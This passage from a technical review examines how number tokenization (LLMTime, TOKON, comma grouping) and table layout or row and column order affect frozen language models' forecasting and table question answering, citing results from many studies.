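| 10000 | 1 ¦ 0 ¦ 0 ¦ 0 ¦ 0 | 100 ¦ 00 | 10 ¦ 000 |

When a tokenizer groups digits from the left, the token 100 can start the number 100, 1000 or 10000. A series that rises from 999 to 1000 then appears to fall from 999 to 100, followed by a separate 0.

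### LLMTime's encoding

LLMTime, the method of Gruver and colleagues, avoids uneven chunks by making GPT-3 read and write one digit at a time. It converts a series x₁, …, x_T to text in five steps:

1. Rescale each value to (xₜ − b) / a, where b = min x − β × (max x − min x) and a is the α-percentile of the shifted values xₜ − b.
2. Keep a fixed number of decimals, usually two or three.
3. Drop the decimal point. Its position is always the same, so it would only use up tokens.
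4. Put a space between the digits, which makes GPT-3's tokenizer give each digit its own token.
5. Put a comma between time steps.

Take the series 120, 130, 150, 140, 160, with β = 0.5, α = 0.5 and two decimals. The range is 40, so b = 120 − 0.5 × 40 = 100. The shifted values are 20, 30, 50, 40 and 60. Their 50th percentile, or median, is 40, so a = 40.

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
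| Original | 120 | 130 | 150 | 140 | 160 |
| After subtracting b | 20 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| After dividing by a | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| As text | 5 0 | 7 5 | 1 2 5 | 1 0 0 | 1 5 0 |

The prompt is "5 0 , 7 5 , 1 2 5 , 1 0 0 , 1 5 0 ,". If the model continues with "1 7 5 ,", removing the spaces and restoring the decimal point gives 1.75, and the forecast is 1.75 × 40 + 100 = 170. One unit in the last digit corresponds to 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 in the original series, so forecasts can only vary in steps of 0.4.

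The two settings control where the number of digits changes. In the example, values below 140 have two digits and the rest have three. If LLMTime divided by the largest value instead of a percentile, almost the whole history would have two digits, and the prompt would contain little evidence that longer numbers can occur. Using a percentile puts some longer numbers in the prompt, so the model can also produce values above any in the history. The offset β leaves room for forecasts below the smallest value in the history. With β = 0, that value becomes zero, and any lower forecast needs a minus sign.

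Gruver and colleagues tune these settings for GPT-3 on the history. They hold back the last part of the history and choose the settings under which the model gives that part the highest probability. This involves no training, but it needs access to the model's token probabilities.

### From digit probabilities to a density

A language model gives probabilities to tokens, whereas forecasters usually want a probability density over continuous values. With two decimals, each string of digits stands for a bin of width 0.01 on the rescaled axis, and with n decimals the width is 10⁻ⁿ. The probability of bin k, written p_k, is the product of the probabilities of the tokens that spell it, including the comma that ends the number. If the probability is spread evenly within the bin, the density at a rescaled value x is p_k divided by the width of the bin:

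log p(x) = log p_k + n log 10

One more term converts this to the original scale. An original value z becomes x = (z − b) / a, so dx/dz = 1/a, and the density has to be divided by a:

log p(z) = log p_k + n log 10 − log a

Suppose the model in the example above gives "1" a probability of 0.8, then "7" 0.5, then "5" 0.25 and then the comma 0.9. The product is 0.09. Dividing by 0.01 gives a density of 9 on the rescaled axis, and dividing by a = 40 gives 0.225 per original unit. This is the same as spreading a probability of 0.09 over the bin from 170 to 170.4.

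The last term, −log a, matters when LLMTime chooses its settings. A very large a would put all the values in the same bin, so the model could predict the text with near certainty. Without the term, LLMTime would choose that setting even though it is useless.

A further correction is needed because the model may put some probability on tokens that cannot be part of a number. If q is the total probability of those tokens, a digit with probability p has a corrected probability of p / (1 − q). For example, 0.45 becomes 0.5 when q is 0.1. OpenAI's interface returned only the five most probable tokens at each step, so Gruver and colleagues had to estimate q from those five.

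Writing values digit by digit lets a model represent probability densities of almost any shape. The first digit narrows the value to one of ten ranges, the next to a tenth of that range, and so on. The density can therefore have two separate peaks, for instance, unlike a single bell curve. Gruver and colleagues trained a small model on 200 samples each from several awkwardly shaped distributions, and it matched or beat standard methods of estimating them. This is evidence that the format is flexible, but it doesn't show whether a frozen model's probabilities are accurate.

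### When spaces help and when they hurt

Gruver and colleagues compared numbers written with and without spaces between digits on one series of Australian wine data. The spaces improved GPT-3's forecasts but made LLaMA-2's worse. Without spaces, GPT-3 could produce an unusual token that disrupted the rest of the forecast. LLaMA-2's tokenizer already separates the digits and gives each space its own token, so "1 2 5" takes five tokens where "125" takes three. The spaced text is also less like the numbers in LLaMA-2's training data. This explanation of the difference is plausible, but one series is weak evidence for it.

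GPT-4, a stronger model on most language tasks, forecast worse than GPT-3 on a benchmark of eight real series. Gruver and colleagues attribute this partly to its tokenizer, which makes it hard to get an unbroken run of single-digit tokens, and they left out the spaces between digits for GPT-4. But some of GPT-4's deficit may have nothing to do with how it tokenizes numbers. OpenAI did not provide GPT-4's probabilities, so they had to use fixed settings instead of tuning them to each series. GPT-4 had also been trained as a chatbot, and the chat versions of LLaMA-2 generally forecast worse than the base versions, although both split numbers the same way.

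Later studies have often kept the spaces without adapting them to the tokenizer. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Time Series Forecasting with LLMs*, describe the same spaced encoding for GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and LLaMA-2. When they asked models for the period of two quarterly series, the answer was consistently 3 instead of the correct 4. They suggest that the answers reflected cycles among the digits instead of the values. They did not test this, but writing the same series with more or fewer digits would be a simple check.

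Evidence also conflicts on whether to use bare digits at all. LLMTime did better than PromptCast, an earlier method that puts the values in an ordinary English question, but the two methods also differ in scaling and spacing. Tang and colleagues found that rewriting a series in a form closer to natural language improved the forecasts. They worked mostly with chat models, while Gruver and colleagues compared LLMTime with PromptCast on GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 70B, so the better format may depend on how the model was trained.

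Madarasingha, Sohrabi and Tari (2025), in *Univariate to Multivariate*, keep the decimal point and use at most two decimal places. A linear shift makes all values positive, so no token is needed for a minus sign. When a prompt contains several variables, the shift also gives each its own range, with the first from 0 to 1, the second from 1 to 2 and so on, so the digit before the decimal point usually shows which variable a number belongs to. They note that Llama's tokenizer splits 3.75 into four tokens, while GPT-4o-mini's keeps 75 as one token. Their method also trains a small network to correct the forecasts, so its accuracy does not isolate the effect of the encoding.

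Yin and colleagues use LLMTime's format for their noise method, writing 22, 25, 28 as "2 2, 2 5, 2 8". With a tokenizer like LLaMA-2's, this format made forecasts worse in the wine example.

### One token per value

Yang (2025), in *TOKON*, makes the opposite choice. TOKON turns each value into a whole number from 0 to 999, for which the tokenizer of GPT-4o-mini has a single token. Without this step, 1023.37 becomes 102, 3, a decimal point and 37, while 950.2 splits differently, so the model first has to work out which tokens belong to the same value. The conversion is

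v = max( min( round( σ_T × (s − m_S) / σ_S + m_T ), 999 ), 0 )

Here s is the original value, and m_S and σ_S are the mean and standard deviation of a sample of the dataset. The target mean m_T is 499.5, the middle of the available range. The target standard deviation σ_T sets how finely TOKON distinguishes between values. Yang chooses σ_T by a search that compares GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with the true answers on 100 series.

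For hourly data on household electric current, the settings were m_S = 4.98, σ_S = 4.99 and σ_T = 24.57. A current of 10 becomes 24.57 × 5.02 / 4.99 + 499.5 = 524.2, which rounds to 524. Converting 524 back gives 9.96, so rounding changes the value by only about 0.04.

Yang tested TOKON on this dataset, forecasting 6 steps ahead, and on monthly economic series, forecasting 18 steps ahead. Yang used three prompts: a plain one, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one that also asked the model to attend to trends and seasonal patterns and calculate carefully. The table shows the root mean squared error (RMSE).

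| Dataset | Prompt | Original numbers | TOKON | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household current | Plain | 4.62 | 4.36 | 5.7% |
| Household current | Step by step | 4.65 | 4.01 | 13.9% |
| Household current | Careful | 4.69 | 3.82 | 18.6% |
| Economic series | Plain | 2,705 | 2,187 | 19.1% |
| Economic series | Step by step | 2,546 | 2,210 | 13.2% |
| Economic series | Careful | 2,997 | 2,162 | 27.8% |

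Yang's text gives the first reduction as 7.74%, but the reduction calculated from the reported errors is 5.7%. The mean absolute error also fell in all six cases, by 9% to 17%.

These gains are consistent, but they don't show that using one token per value caused them. TOKON also rescales the series, removes the decimals and limits the range. For the economic series, σ_T was 312.31, so every value above about 8,755 becomes 999, and the model cannot forecast above that limit. Yang acknowledges that this could cause large errors on outliers. But the limit also rules out extremely high forecasts, which would reduce the RMSE with any tokenizer. A better control would give the model the same whole numbers with their digits spaced apart, so that only the tokens differed.

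TOKON also depends on the tokenizer more than Yang suggests. A model with single-digit tokens reads 524 as three tokens, so the method still simplifies the numbers but no longer puts each value in one token.

In theory, single digits are preferable because a model has to choose a whole token in one step. Writing 578 as one token means choosing all three digits at once, while with one token per digit the model can choose the 5 first and then take it into account when choosing the 7. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, tested how this affects learning by training small models from scratch to add three-digit numbers. They varied the form of the question and the form of the answer separately, and wrote the digits in reverse order to make carrying easier. The table shows the accuracy of the saved models from the five best training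 runs for each combination.

| Question | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% |
| Single digits | Whole number | 98.9% |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 98.6% |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the form of the answer is what matters. The training curves support this, because models that answered in single digits learned faster and more reliably. The accuracies in the table support it less, since the two mixed combinations were about equally accurate. Clearer evidence came from inside the models. Just before answering, models that wrote single digits held readable information about little more than the first digit, while those that wrote whole numbers held information about all three digits.

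A frozen model has already learned to use its own tokens, so these results don't show that TOKON makes the task harder for GPT-4o-mini. An error in the last digit is also often harmless in forecasting, unlike in addition. LLMTime breaks each forecast value into easy choices but makes the series longer, and only about 300 observations fitted into GPT-3's prompt. TOKON shortens the series by a factor of two or three but requires one choice among a thousand options. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), lists the two encodings as alternative designs. Neither Gruver and colleagues nor Yang compared them on the same model.

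Some researchers give numbers an encoding that contains their value. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) propose BitTokens, which represent any number as one token built from its binary form. A model has to be trained to read such tokens, so a frozen model can't use them.

### Grouping digits from the right

For models that group digits in threes, it can help to move the boundaries between the groups. Singh and Strouse give this example, in which commas make the groups start from the right:

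| | Without commas | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 ¦ 208 ¦ 0 | 8 ¦ 302 ¦ 080 |
| Second number | 352 ¦ 945 ¦ 6 | 3 ¦ 529 ¦ 456 |
| Sum | 118 ¦ 315 ¦ 36 | 11 ¦ 831 ¦ 536 |

Commas line up each group of digits in a sum with the two groups added to produce it. Without commas, the groups don't line up when the sum has one more digit than the numbers being added. On 90 additions of numbers with seven to nine digits, with eight solved examples in the prompt, adding commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

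GPT-3.5 did about as well when Singh and Strouse replaced the commas with spaces, full stops, dollar signs or hash signs. This suggests that commas don't help just because people often write large numbers with them. Adding separators to groups of digits that started from the left didn't help, and neither did adding spaces around the plus and equals signs, so the benefit probably doesn't come from extra tokens giving the model more steps in which to calculate.

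The errors also suggest that the way digits are grouped into tokens is the cause. In a larger set of 1,300 additions, GPT-3.5 did almost as well without commas as with them when the answer was as long as one of the numbers being added. When the answer was longer than both, its accuracy without commas fell to 8.25%. Nearly all its wrong answers in these cases had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, so the errors began where the second token began. The number of carries made little difference.

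GPT-3.5 could also add the commas itself. When the examples in the prompt showed it how to repeat the question with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the question already had commas. Writing only the answer with commas helped much less. Repeating the question with commas is useful for a frozen model because it requires no control over the tokenizer.

These results may matter less for forecasting than for addition, because a forecast rarely needs an exact sum of two eight-digit numbers. But the digit groups shift in the same way when a rising series passes from 999 to 1,000 or from 9,999 to 10,000.

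### Changing the tokens but not the text

A tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows other splits. Someone who runs an open model can supply the tokens for one of these other splits directly. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well frozen models handle splits that never appeared in training.

The tests used 20 benchmarks and two kinds of split, a random one into smaller tokens than usual and one that gave every character its own token. The table shows the average share of its normal score that each model kept.

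| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

For two of the three models, this is a small loss for such a large change in the input. Some individual losses were larger than the averages, though. With single characters, OLMo-2's score on GSM8K word problems fell from 73.9% to 38.1%, while Qwen-2.5's fell only from 87.3% to 78.8%.

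Splitting numbers into tokens in an unusual way can also improve results. Zheng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. The tokenizer normally splits 8492079913 into 849 ¦ 207 ¦ 991 ¦ 3. Splitting it into 8 ¦ 492 ¦ 079 ¦ 913 instead raised the model's accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%. This is a cleaner experiment than adding commas, because the text and the number of tokens stay the same, so the gain must come from the position of the boundaries. Splitting text into single characters also helped Llama-3.1-8B on some tasks. Its accuracy rose from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a piece of code, and from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters.

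The robustness comes from a later stage of training, in which developers teach a model to answer instructions. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, responded to character-level prompts with garbled words such as "haviin". Zheng and colleagues found evidence that both kinds of model treat the odd tokens as misspellings. A base model continues in the same misspelled style, while a model trained on instructions writes a normal reply. Imitating the prompt could help with forecasting, because LLMTime needs a continuation in exactly the same format. That might be one reason the base versions of LLaMA-2 forecast better than the chat versions, but Zheng and colleagues did not test forecasting.

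### Which findings hold for newer models?

Reddy and colleagues partly rechecked the effect of commas by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and five smaller models 336 arithmetic problems in six number formats. Some models did at least as well with the usual English commas as with no separators, which agrees with Singh and Strouse. Formats from other countries generally lowered accuracy. The format common in continental Europe and Latin America, which writes 922,436.38 as 922.436,38, lowered it most. In a statistical model of the results, the odds of a right answer in this format were about a tenth of those in the English format. At that ratio, a model that solved 90% of the problems in the English format would solve about 48% in this one.

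This seems to conflict with the finding that any separator works as well as a comma. However, Singh and Strouse always put solved examples in the prompt. When Reddy and colleagues added two examples, performance improved by 20% to 60%, whereas naming the separators in the prompt had almost no effect. Singh and Strouse also used only whole numbers, while the full stop in 4.359 could mark either thousands or decimals.

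Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on all the formatted problems. Reddy and colleagues suggest that its single-digit tokens may be part of the reason, since it was the only large model in the study known to use them. But Qwen3-4B also uses single-digit tokens, and its best results were comparable to those of the large models, so these tokens alone can't explain Gemini's poor results.

Changing the digits themselves lowered accuracy far more. When Reddy and colleagues wrote the problems with digits from 20 other scripts, such as Devanagari or Thai, the large models' accuracy fell by 66% to 87% on average. The models could usually recognise the digits, since they converted 77% to 92% of such numbers correctly when asked only to convert them. Listing the equivalent of each digit in the prompt helped the most. The models also had to answer in the same script, so some of the loss may come from writing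 the numbers rather than reading them.

Frontier models have less room to improve at plain addition than they did in 2023. Kreitner and colleagues tested eight frontier models from 2025 on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Nearly all of them compared and sorted numbers perfectly, and they did very well at addition. Multiplication and division were still difficult without long reasoning, and the models that did well used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens per calculation. The study did not vary how the digits were grouped, so it doesn't show whether grouping still matters for these models.

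The forecasting results are harder to update. OpenAI has withdrawn text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, so Cao and Wang (2024) had to run LLMTime on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in *An Evaluation of Standard Statistical Models and LLMs on Time Series Forecasting*. Yang tested TOKON only on GPT-4o-mini. The newer experiments with commas and scripts concern arithmetic, so they do not show whether a current model forecasts better from spaced digits, plain digits or one token per value.

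Papers often don't report how models split numbers, which makes it harder to compare results across models. Baeumel and colleagues reviewed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025 and found that only 11 mentioned this. Another 83 compared models that split numbers differently without saying so.

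## How does the layout of a table or record change the answer?

A table has two dimensions, but a prompt is a single sequence of text, so someone has to decide how to write out the rows and columns. This is called serialisation. Here is a small table of flats in four common layouts.

Sentences:

```
The flat is A, the number of rooms is 2, the area is 54 and the rent is 900.
The flat is B, the number of rooms is 3, the area is 71 and the rent is 1150.
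```

CSV (comma-separated values):

```
flat,rooms,area,rent
A,2,54,900
B,3,71,1150
```

JSON:

```
[{"flat": "A", "rooms": 2, "area": 54, "rent": 900},
 {"flat": "B", "rooms": 3, "area": 71, "rent": 1150}]
```

Markdown:

```
| flat | rooms | area | rent |
|------|-------|------|------|
| A    | 2     | 54   | 900  |
| B    | 3     | 71   | 1150 |
```

The values are the same in all four layouts, but their distance from the column names differs. To find the rent of flat B in the JSON or the sentences, a model can look for the word "rent" just before a number. CSV and Markdown give the column names only once, so the model has to match the fourth value in the row with the fourth name in the header, which is easy with four columns and harder with forty. To find the highest rent, the model must compare values across rows, and the repeated names in JSON put more text between them. *TABQAWORLD*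 (2026) reports this trade-off. JSON helped models look up single values but hurt them on calculations that run through several rows in order.

CSV is the shortest of the four layouts. Markdown marks the header with a separate line, and the survey *Toward Real-World Table Agents* (2025) lists it as the most common choice. Sentences are the closest to ordinary text, but *Innovative tokenisation of structured data for LLM training* (2025) points out that a badly worded template can make them ambiguous.

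A change of layout is harmless if someone who saw only the new text could still work out the right answer. Turning the CSV above into JSON is harmless, but renaming the "rent" column "X3" is not, because it removes the column's meaning. Shuffling the rows is harmless for a list of flats, but in a time series it loses the order unless every row includes its date. Only harmless changes test a model's robustness, since a drop in accuracy after any other change may just be due to missing information.

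### Predicting from rows in the prompt

Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, tested harmless changes on a task called data fitting, in which the prompt lists rows of inputs with their outcomes and the model predicts the outcome for a new row. They generated the data themselves, which rules out contamination. They used a linear rule like Demir and Doğan's, with ten inputs, coefficients between 0 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The inputs came from either a normal or an exponential distribution. GPT-4o-mini received 10, 20 or 500 example rows written as sentences and predicted 1,000 new outcomes. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 4,000 rows.

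They then made one change at a time. They renamed the variables from "X0" to "First_Variable" and so on, shuffled the columns, rounded the values from 15 digits to 10, switched from sentences to JSON, or reversed the order of the examples. Their measure of sensitivity is the relative change in the mean absolute error:

sensitivity = |MAE after − MAE before| / MAE before

These are the results for normally distributed inputs:

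| Change | 10 examples | 20 examples | 500 examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable names | 26.1% | 28.0% | 29.5% | 2.2% |
| Column order | 3.5% | 0.1% | 11.7% | 0.1% |
| Number of digits | 1.6% | 5.7% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| JSON format | 5.7% | 7.9% | 5.8% | 23.8% |
| Row order | 34.0% | 25.9% | 9.8% | 5.1% |

For the fine-tuned model, "row order" means the order of the rows during training.

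The largest effect in the study was an 82% change in error, which came from renaming the variables when the inputs were exponential and the prompt had 10 examples. The measure ignores the direction of the change, but if the error rose, it went from 0.87 to about 1.59, the same as always predicting the average outcome. Reversing the examples in the same setting raised the error to 1.48, which is not much better than predicting the average.

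The percentages are relative to very different errors. The fine-tuned model had an error of only 0.12, so a change of 24% is about 0.03. With 10 examples the error was 0.92, so a change of 26% is about 0.24. Ten noisy examples are barely enough to determine ten coefficients by any method, so unstable predictions are not surprising. The results with 500 examples are stronger evidence against the model. Liu and colleagues trained a linear regression on 4,000 rows, and its error was 0.08. GPT-4o-mini's error with 500 examples was 0.93, slightly worse than with 10, and renaming the variables still changed it by 29%.

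Liu and colleagues also ran the unaltered prompts a second time, a control that Barker and colleagues' arithmetic study lacked. Even when configured to be as deterministic as possible, GPT-4o-mini gave slightly different predictions on the second run. But changing the layout altered the predictions significantly more than repeating the prompt did in all but two settings, both with the fine-tuned model.

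Their comparison with conventional methods is less fair. Reordering or rounding the data changed the error of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, by at most 0.15%, about as much as changing only its random seed. However, they trained the forest on 4,000 rows. Shuffling the columns changed the error of TabPFN, a model built for predicting from tables, by 2.8% with 10 examples and by 0.75% with 4,000, so a forest trained on 10 rows might also have been less stable.

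The 82% also comes from one model and one dataset. When Llama-3-8B-instruct was tested on exponential inputs with 10 and 20 examples, its error never changed by more than 10%, and renaming the variables changed it by less than 3%.

Telling the model to ignore the order of the examples helped only partly. Liu and colleagues reversed the examples and added a sentence saying they were in no particular order. With 10 exponential examples, the sentence reduced the error from 1.48 to 1.26, still far above the 0.87 with the original order. With 500 examples, the error rose from 0.80 to 0.83. They didn't test the sentence with the examples in their original order, so its own effect on accuracy is unknown.

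The model may be sensitive to order because of how it distributes its attention, which is the weight it gives to each earlier token when it calculates the next one. Llama-3-8B-instruct gave more attention to the first and last examples than to those in the middle, and it did the same with the variables within each example. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the variables, the first and last positions still received more attention. This is consistent with the sensitivity to order, but they did not test whether altering the attention would make the predictions more stable.

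### Comparing table formats

Most studies of table formats test models on questions about a table rather than on numerical predictions. Early studies, such as the commonly cited *Table Meets LLM* (Sui et al., 2024), found that the format mattered. The differences are much smaller in more recent models.

Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 questions about 1,089 artificial tables. They compared existing formats with LTEM, their extension of Markdown that adds symbols for merged cells. The table shows the average share of answers that matched the expected answer and the average table length.

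| Format | Correct | Tokens per table |
|---|---|---|
| CSV | 80.8% | 149 |
| Markdown | 81.0% | 217 |
| LTEM | 81.3% | 228 |
| HTML | 81.2% | 392 |
| LaTeX | 77.7% | 227 |

Apart from LaTeX, the formats score within half a point of each other. Much of LaTeX's deficit may come from scoring. The answer-checking program couldn't interpret 2.7% of the answers about LaTeX tables, compared with 0.1% for HTML, which accounts for up to 2.6 points of the 3.5-point gap between the two formats. On HiTab, a set of real tables from Wikipedia and statistical reports, LaTeX did about as well as HTML (29.2% and 29.5%).

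It is odd that CSV did so well, because CSV and Markdown cannot represent merged cells. Suppose a table has the heading "2025" above two columns, rent and fees, and "2026" above another two. In CSV the headings become

```
,2025,,2026,
flat,rent,fees,rent,fees
```

and nothing shows whether the blank after 2025 belongs to that year or is simply empty. Converting such a table to CSV therefore removes information, and accuracy should fall on questions that depend on it. The selection of questions may have hidden this. Kim and colleagues kept a question only if two small models both gave the answer that GPT-5-mini had written for it, which probably removed many of the questions that depend on a complicated heading. Generating a table is a stricter test of what a format can express. When models had to write out HiTab tables from a description, the similarity to the original was 0.91 for HTML,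 0.62 for CSV and 0.55 for Markdown.

Other recent comparisons disagree about which format is best. Xing, He and colleagues (2025), in *MMTU*, tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and their non-reasoning counterparts, GPT-5-Chat and DeepSeek-V3, on 25 kinds of professional work with tables. The models were less sensitive to format than those in earlier studies, especially the two reasoning models. HTML was somewhat worse than the other formats, and JSON gave the two non-reasoning models an advantage. Xing and colleagues attribute the JSON advantage to its repeated column names, which help most in long tables. But in *TeleTables* (2026), a test on telecommunications documents, HTML was the best format for most models, though the Llama models did slightly better with Markdown.

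*OfficeQA Pro* (2026) compared HTML with a version of Markdown that preserves nested headings, using 11 AI agents that search a large collection of documents. Seven of the agents gave more correct answers with HTML. If the formats were equally good, HTML would win at least 7 of 11 comparisons about 27% of the time, so this result is not evidence of a general advantage. The better format may vary by developer, since every GPT model did at least as well with HTML, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did clearly better with Markdown. The best format for a frozen model probably depends on what its developer trained it on, and users can find it only by trying several.

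The difference in token count is more consistent. In *TeleTables*, Markdown needed 42% fewer tokens than HTML, with competitive accuracy. The saving shrinks when the prompt also contains a long document. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) found a saving of 8% to 17% in that case, and accuracy with Markdown ranged from 0.7 points lower to 4.7 points higher.

### Shuffling rows and columns

The order of a table's rows and columns seems to matter more than its format. In *The Power of Order*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) shuffled small tables of about ten rows and four or five columns, keeping the header at the top and each column under its own name. The questions came from WTQ (based on Wikipedia tables), TATQA (based on financial reports) and FeTaQA (which asks for free-form answers). Gemini-2.5 scored each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the correct one, without seeing the table.

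| Questions | Model | Original | All shuffled | Rows reversed | Columns reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTQ | Gemini-2.5 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| WTQ | GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| TATQA | Gemini-2.5 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| TATQA | GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| FeTaQA | Gemini-2.5 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| FeTaQA | GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

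These are large losses for such small tables, if the shuffles really left the correct answers unchanged. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) gives two conditions for reordering rows without changing the correct answer: the question must not refer to positions, such as the last row, and values such as dates and ranks must stay attached to their rows. Dong and colleagues applied the first condition by searching the questions for words like "first", "last" and "top" and checking the matches by hand. They removed 3% of the WTQ questions and none from TATQA.

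This procedure checks the questions but not the tables. In a financial report, a row labelled "Other" or "Total" often belongs to the heading above it, and a shuffle separates the two, which would make some questions impossible to answer. The TATQA results fit this explanation. Reversing the rows keeps the lines of a group next to each other, and GPT-4o lost only 0.01. Randomly shuffling the rows and columns breaks up the groups, and GPT-4o lost 0.28. Shuffling the columns accounts for part of that loss, so shuffling only the rows would be a better test.

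Dong and colleagues also tried 20 random orders of each table and kept the one with the worst answer. This lowers the score of any model that makes occasional errors, even if order has no effect. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering correctly each time would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.65 on WTQ at its worst order and 0.78 at a single random order. If it had an independent 78% chance of success on every question and every order, it would almost never have got all 20 right. The failures must therefore be concentrated on certain questions, which GPT-4o seems to get wrong under most new orders. Either the shuffle removed something needed to answer those questions, or GPT-4o relied on the original arrangement, such as rows sorted by date.

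For open models, they searched for the worst order more efficiently. A table with eight rows and eight columns has about 1.6 billion possible arrangements, too many to test. Their method works as follows:

1. Represent the order of the rows as a grid of weights between 0 and 1 in which every row and column adds up to 1, so that each position holds a blend of several table rows. Do the same for the columns.
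2. Calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of the correct answer.
3. Adjust the weights to lower that probability, with a penalty for blending.
4. After 20 rounds, replace the weights with the nearest real ordering.

On WTQ, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.46 with the original tables, 0.31 with a random order and 0.22 with the order this search found. In one example, the model was asked which sports competition had the largest average attendance, and it answered correctly from the original table. After the reordering, it copied out much of the table with mistakes and never named the competition. Its attention to the cell with the right answer fell by more than a factor of four.

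Shuffling columns hurt performance more than shuffling rows, and Xing and colleagues found the same with newer models, including GPT-5. They left the three leftmost columns in place because these usually identify what a row is about. Dong and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from serialisation, since moving a column changes the text of every row, while moving a row leaves the text within it intact.

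### A frozen encoder with a trained network on top

In all these experiments, the relation between the table and the right answer stayed the same. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies concept shift, where that relation changes. Concept shifts are common in tables because tables leave out variables that affect the answer. For example, two people with the same age, education and occupation may have different incomes in different US states because of the local economy, which the table has no column for.

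Only part of their system is frozen. It works in three steps:

1. A template turns each person's record into sentences of the form "The [feature name] is [value]", with a description of the task. Zeng and colleagues took this approach from TabLLM, a 2023 method by Hegselmann and colleagues, who got their best results from a plain template.
2. A frozen language model, e5-Mistral-7B-Instruct, converts the text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers.
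3. A small neural network predicts the answer from the embedding. Zeng and colleagues trained this network on 20,000 labelled records from one state, the source.

They then tested the system on another state, the target. The data came from the American Community Survey, and the three tasks were to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, still lives at the same address as a year ago, or has public health insurance. Pairing each of the 51 source states (the fifty states and one state-level area) with 50 targets gives 2,550 pairs per task and 7,650 in total. They compared 22 algorithms in more than 261,000 configurations. The most important competitors were tree ensembles such as XGBoost, which combine many decision trees and work directly on the table.

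Their main summary figure is the share of state pairs on which a method came first. It includes only pairs where the best method beat the runner-up by more than one percentage point:

share best = (pairs with a clear winner that the method won) / (all pairs with a clear winner)

| Task | No training on the target | Trained on 32 target records |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Same address | 78% | 86% |
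| Public insurance | 45% | 56% |

These percentages can make the advantage look larger than it is. If only 400 of the 2,550 income pairs had a clear winner, 85% would mean 340 wins, and the other 2,150 pairs would be near-ties. Zeng and colleagues conclude that embeddings without further training do not consistently beat tree ensembles. On the insurance task, the small network did worse with embeddings than with the original table.

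Training the network further on 32 labelled records from the target state helped most where the shift was severe. On the insurance task, it raised macro F1, which gives both answers equal weight, by an average of 1.2 points over all pairs and 5.4 points over the 500 pairs with the largest concept shift. On those 500 pairs, the system beat XGBoost by 2.2 points. However, Zeng and colleagues had used XGBoost to measure the shift, so they may have selected pairs on which XGBoost did unusually badly.

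All the methods used 32 labelled target records to choose their settings, but the system needs another 32 for further training. Zeng and colleagues checked whether using the extra records to choose settings would have worked just as well. Further training was clearly the better use on the address and insurance tasks, but it made little difference on the income task.

They explain the benefit of embeddings with a known limit on how badly a model can do after a shift. In simplified form it is

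target error ≤ lowest possible target error + sampling error + 2(1 − α)D + 2(1 − α)J

Here α is the weight that training gives to the target records, and D measures how much the inputs differ between the states. J is the smallest combined error, source plus target, that a single prediction rule can achieve. In Michel's extreme case, where every label flips, J would be 1. Zeng and colleagues suggest that embeddings make J smaller because the language model has general world knowledge.

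That can only be part of the explanation. The record is the encoder's sole input, so two people with identical records get identical embeddings even if they live in different states and have different incomes. Embeddings may make a good shared rule easier for a small network to learn, but they can't add information missing from the record.

Text about the state can supply it, and Zeng and colleagues tried this too. They made a second embedding from Wikipedia's description of each state's economy, from background written by GPT-4, or from 32 labelled target records written out as text, and joined it to the first. Without further training, the Wikipedia and GPT-4 texts improved predictions of income but worsened predictions about addresses.

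The version with 32 written-out records is the closest to using a fully frozen model, because moving to a new state changes only the text, not the trained network. It did about as well as further training on 32 records for income, but worse on the other two tasks. For addresses, it was worse than making no adjustment.

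## How well do frozen models forecast noisy time series?

Noise changes the values in a time series by small random amounts, whereas changing the layout of a table leaves its values intact. Almost every measured series contains some noise. A good forecaster has to continue the underlying signal without treating each fluctuation as part of the pattern.

### LLMTime's claim

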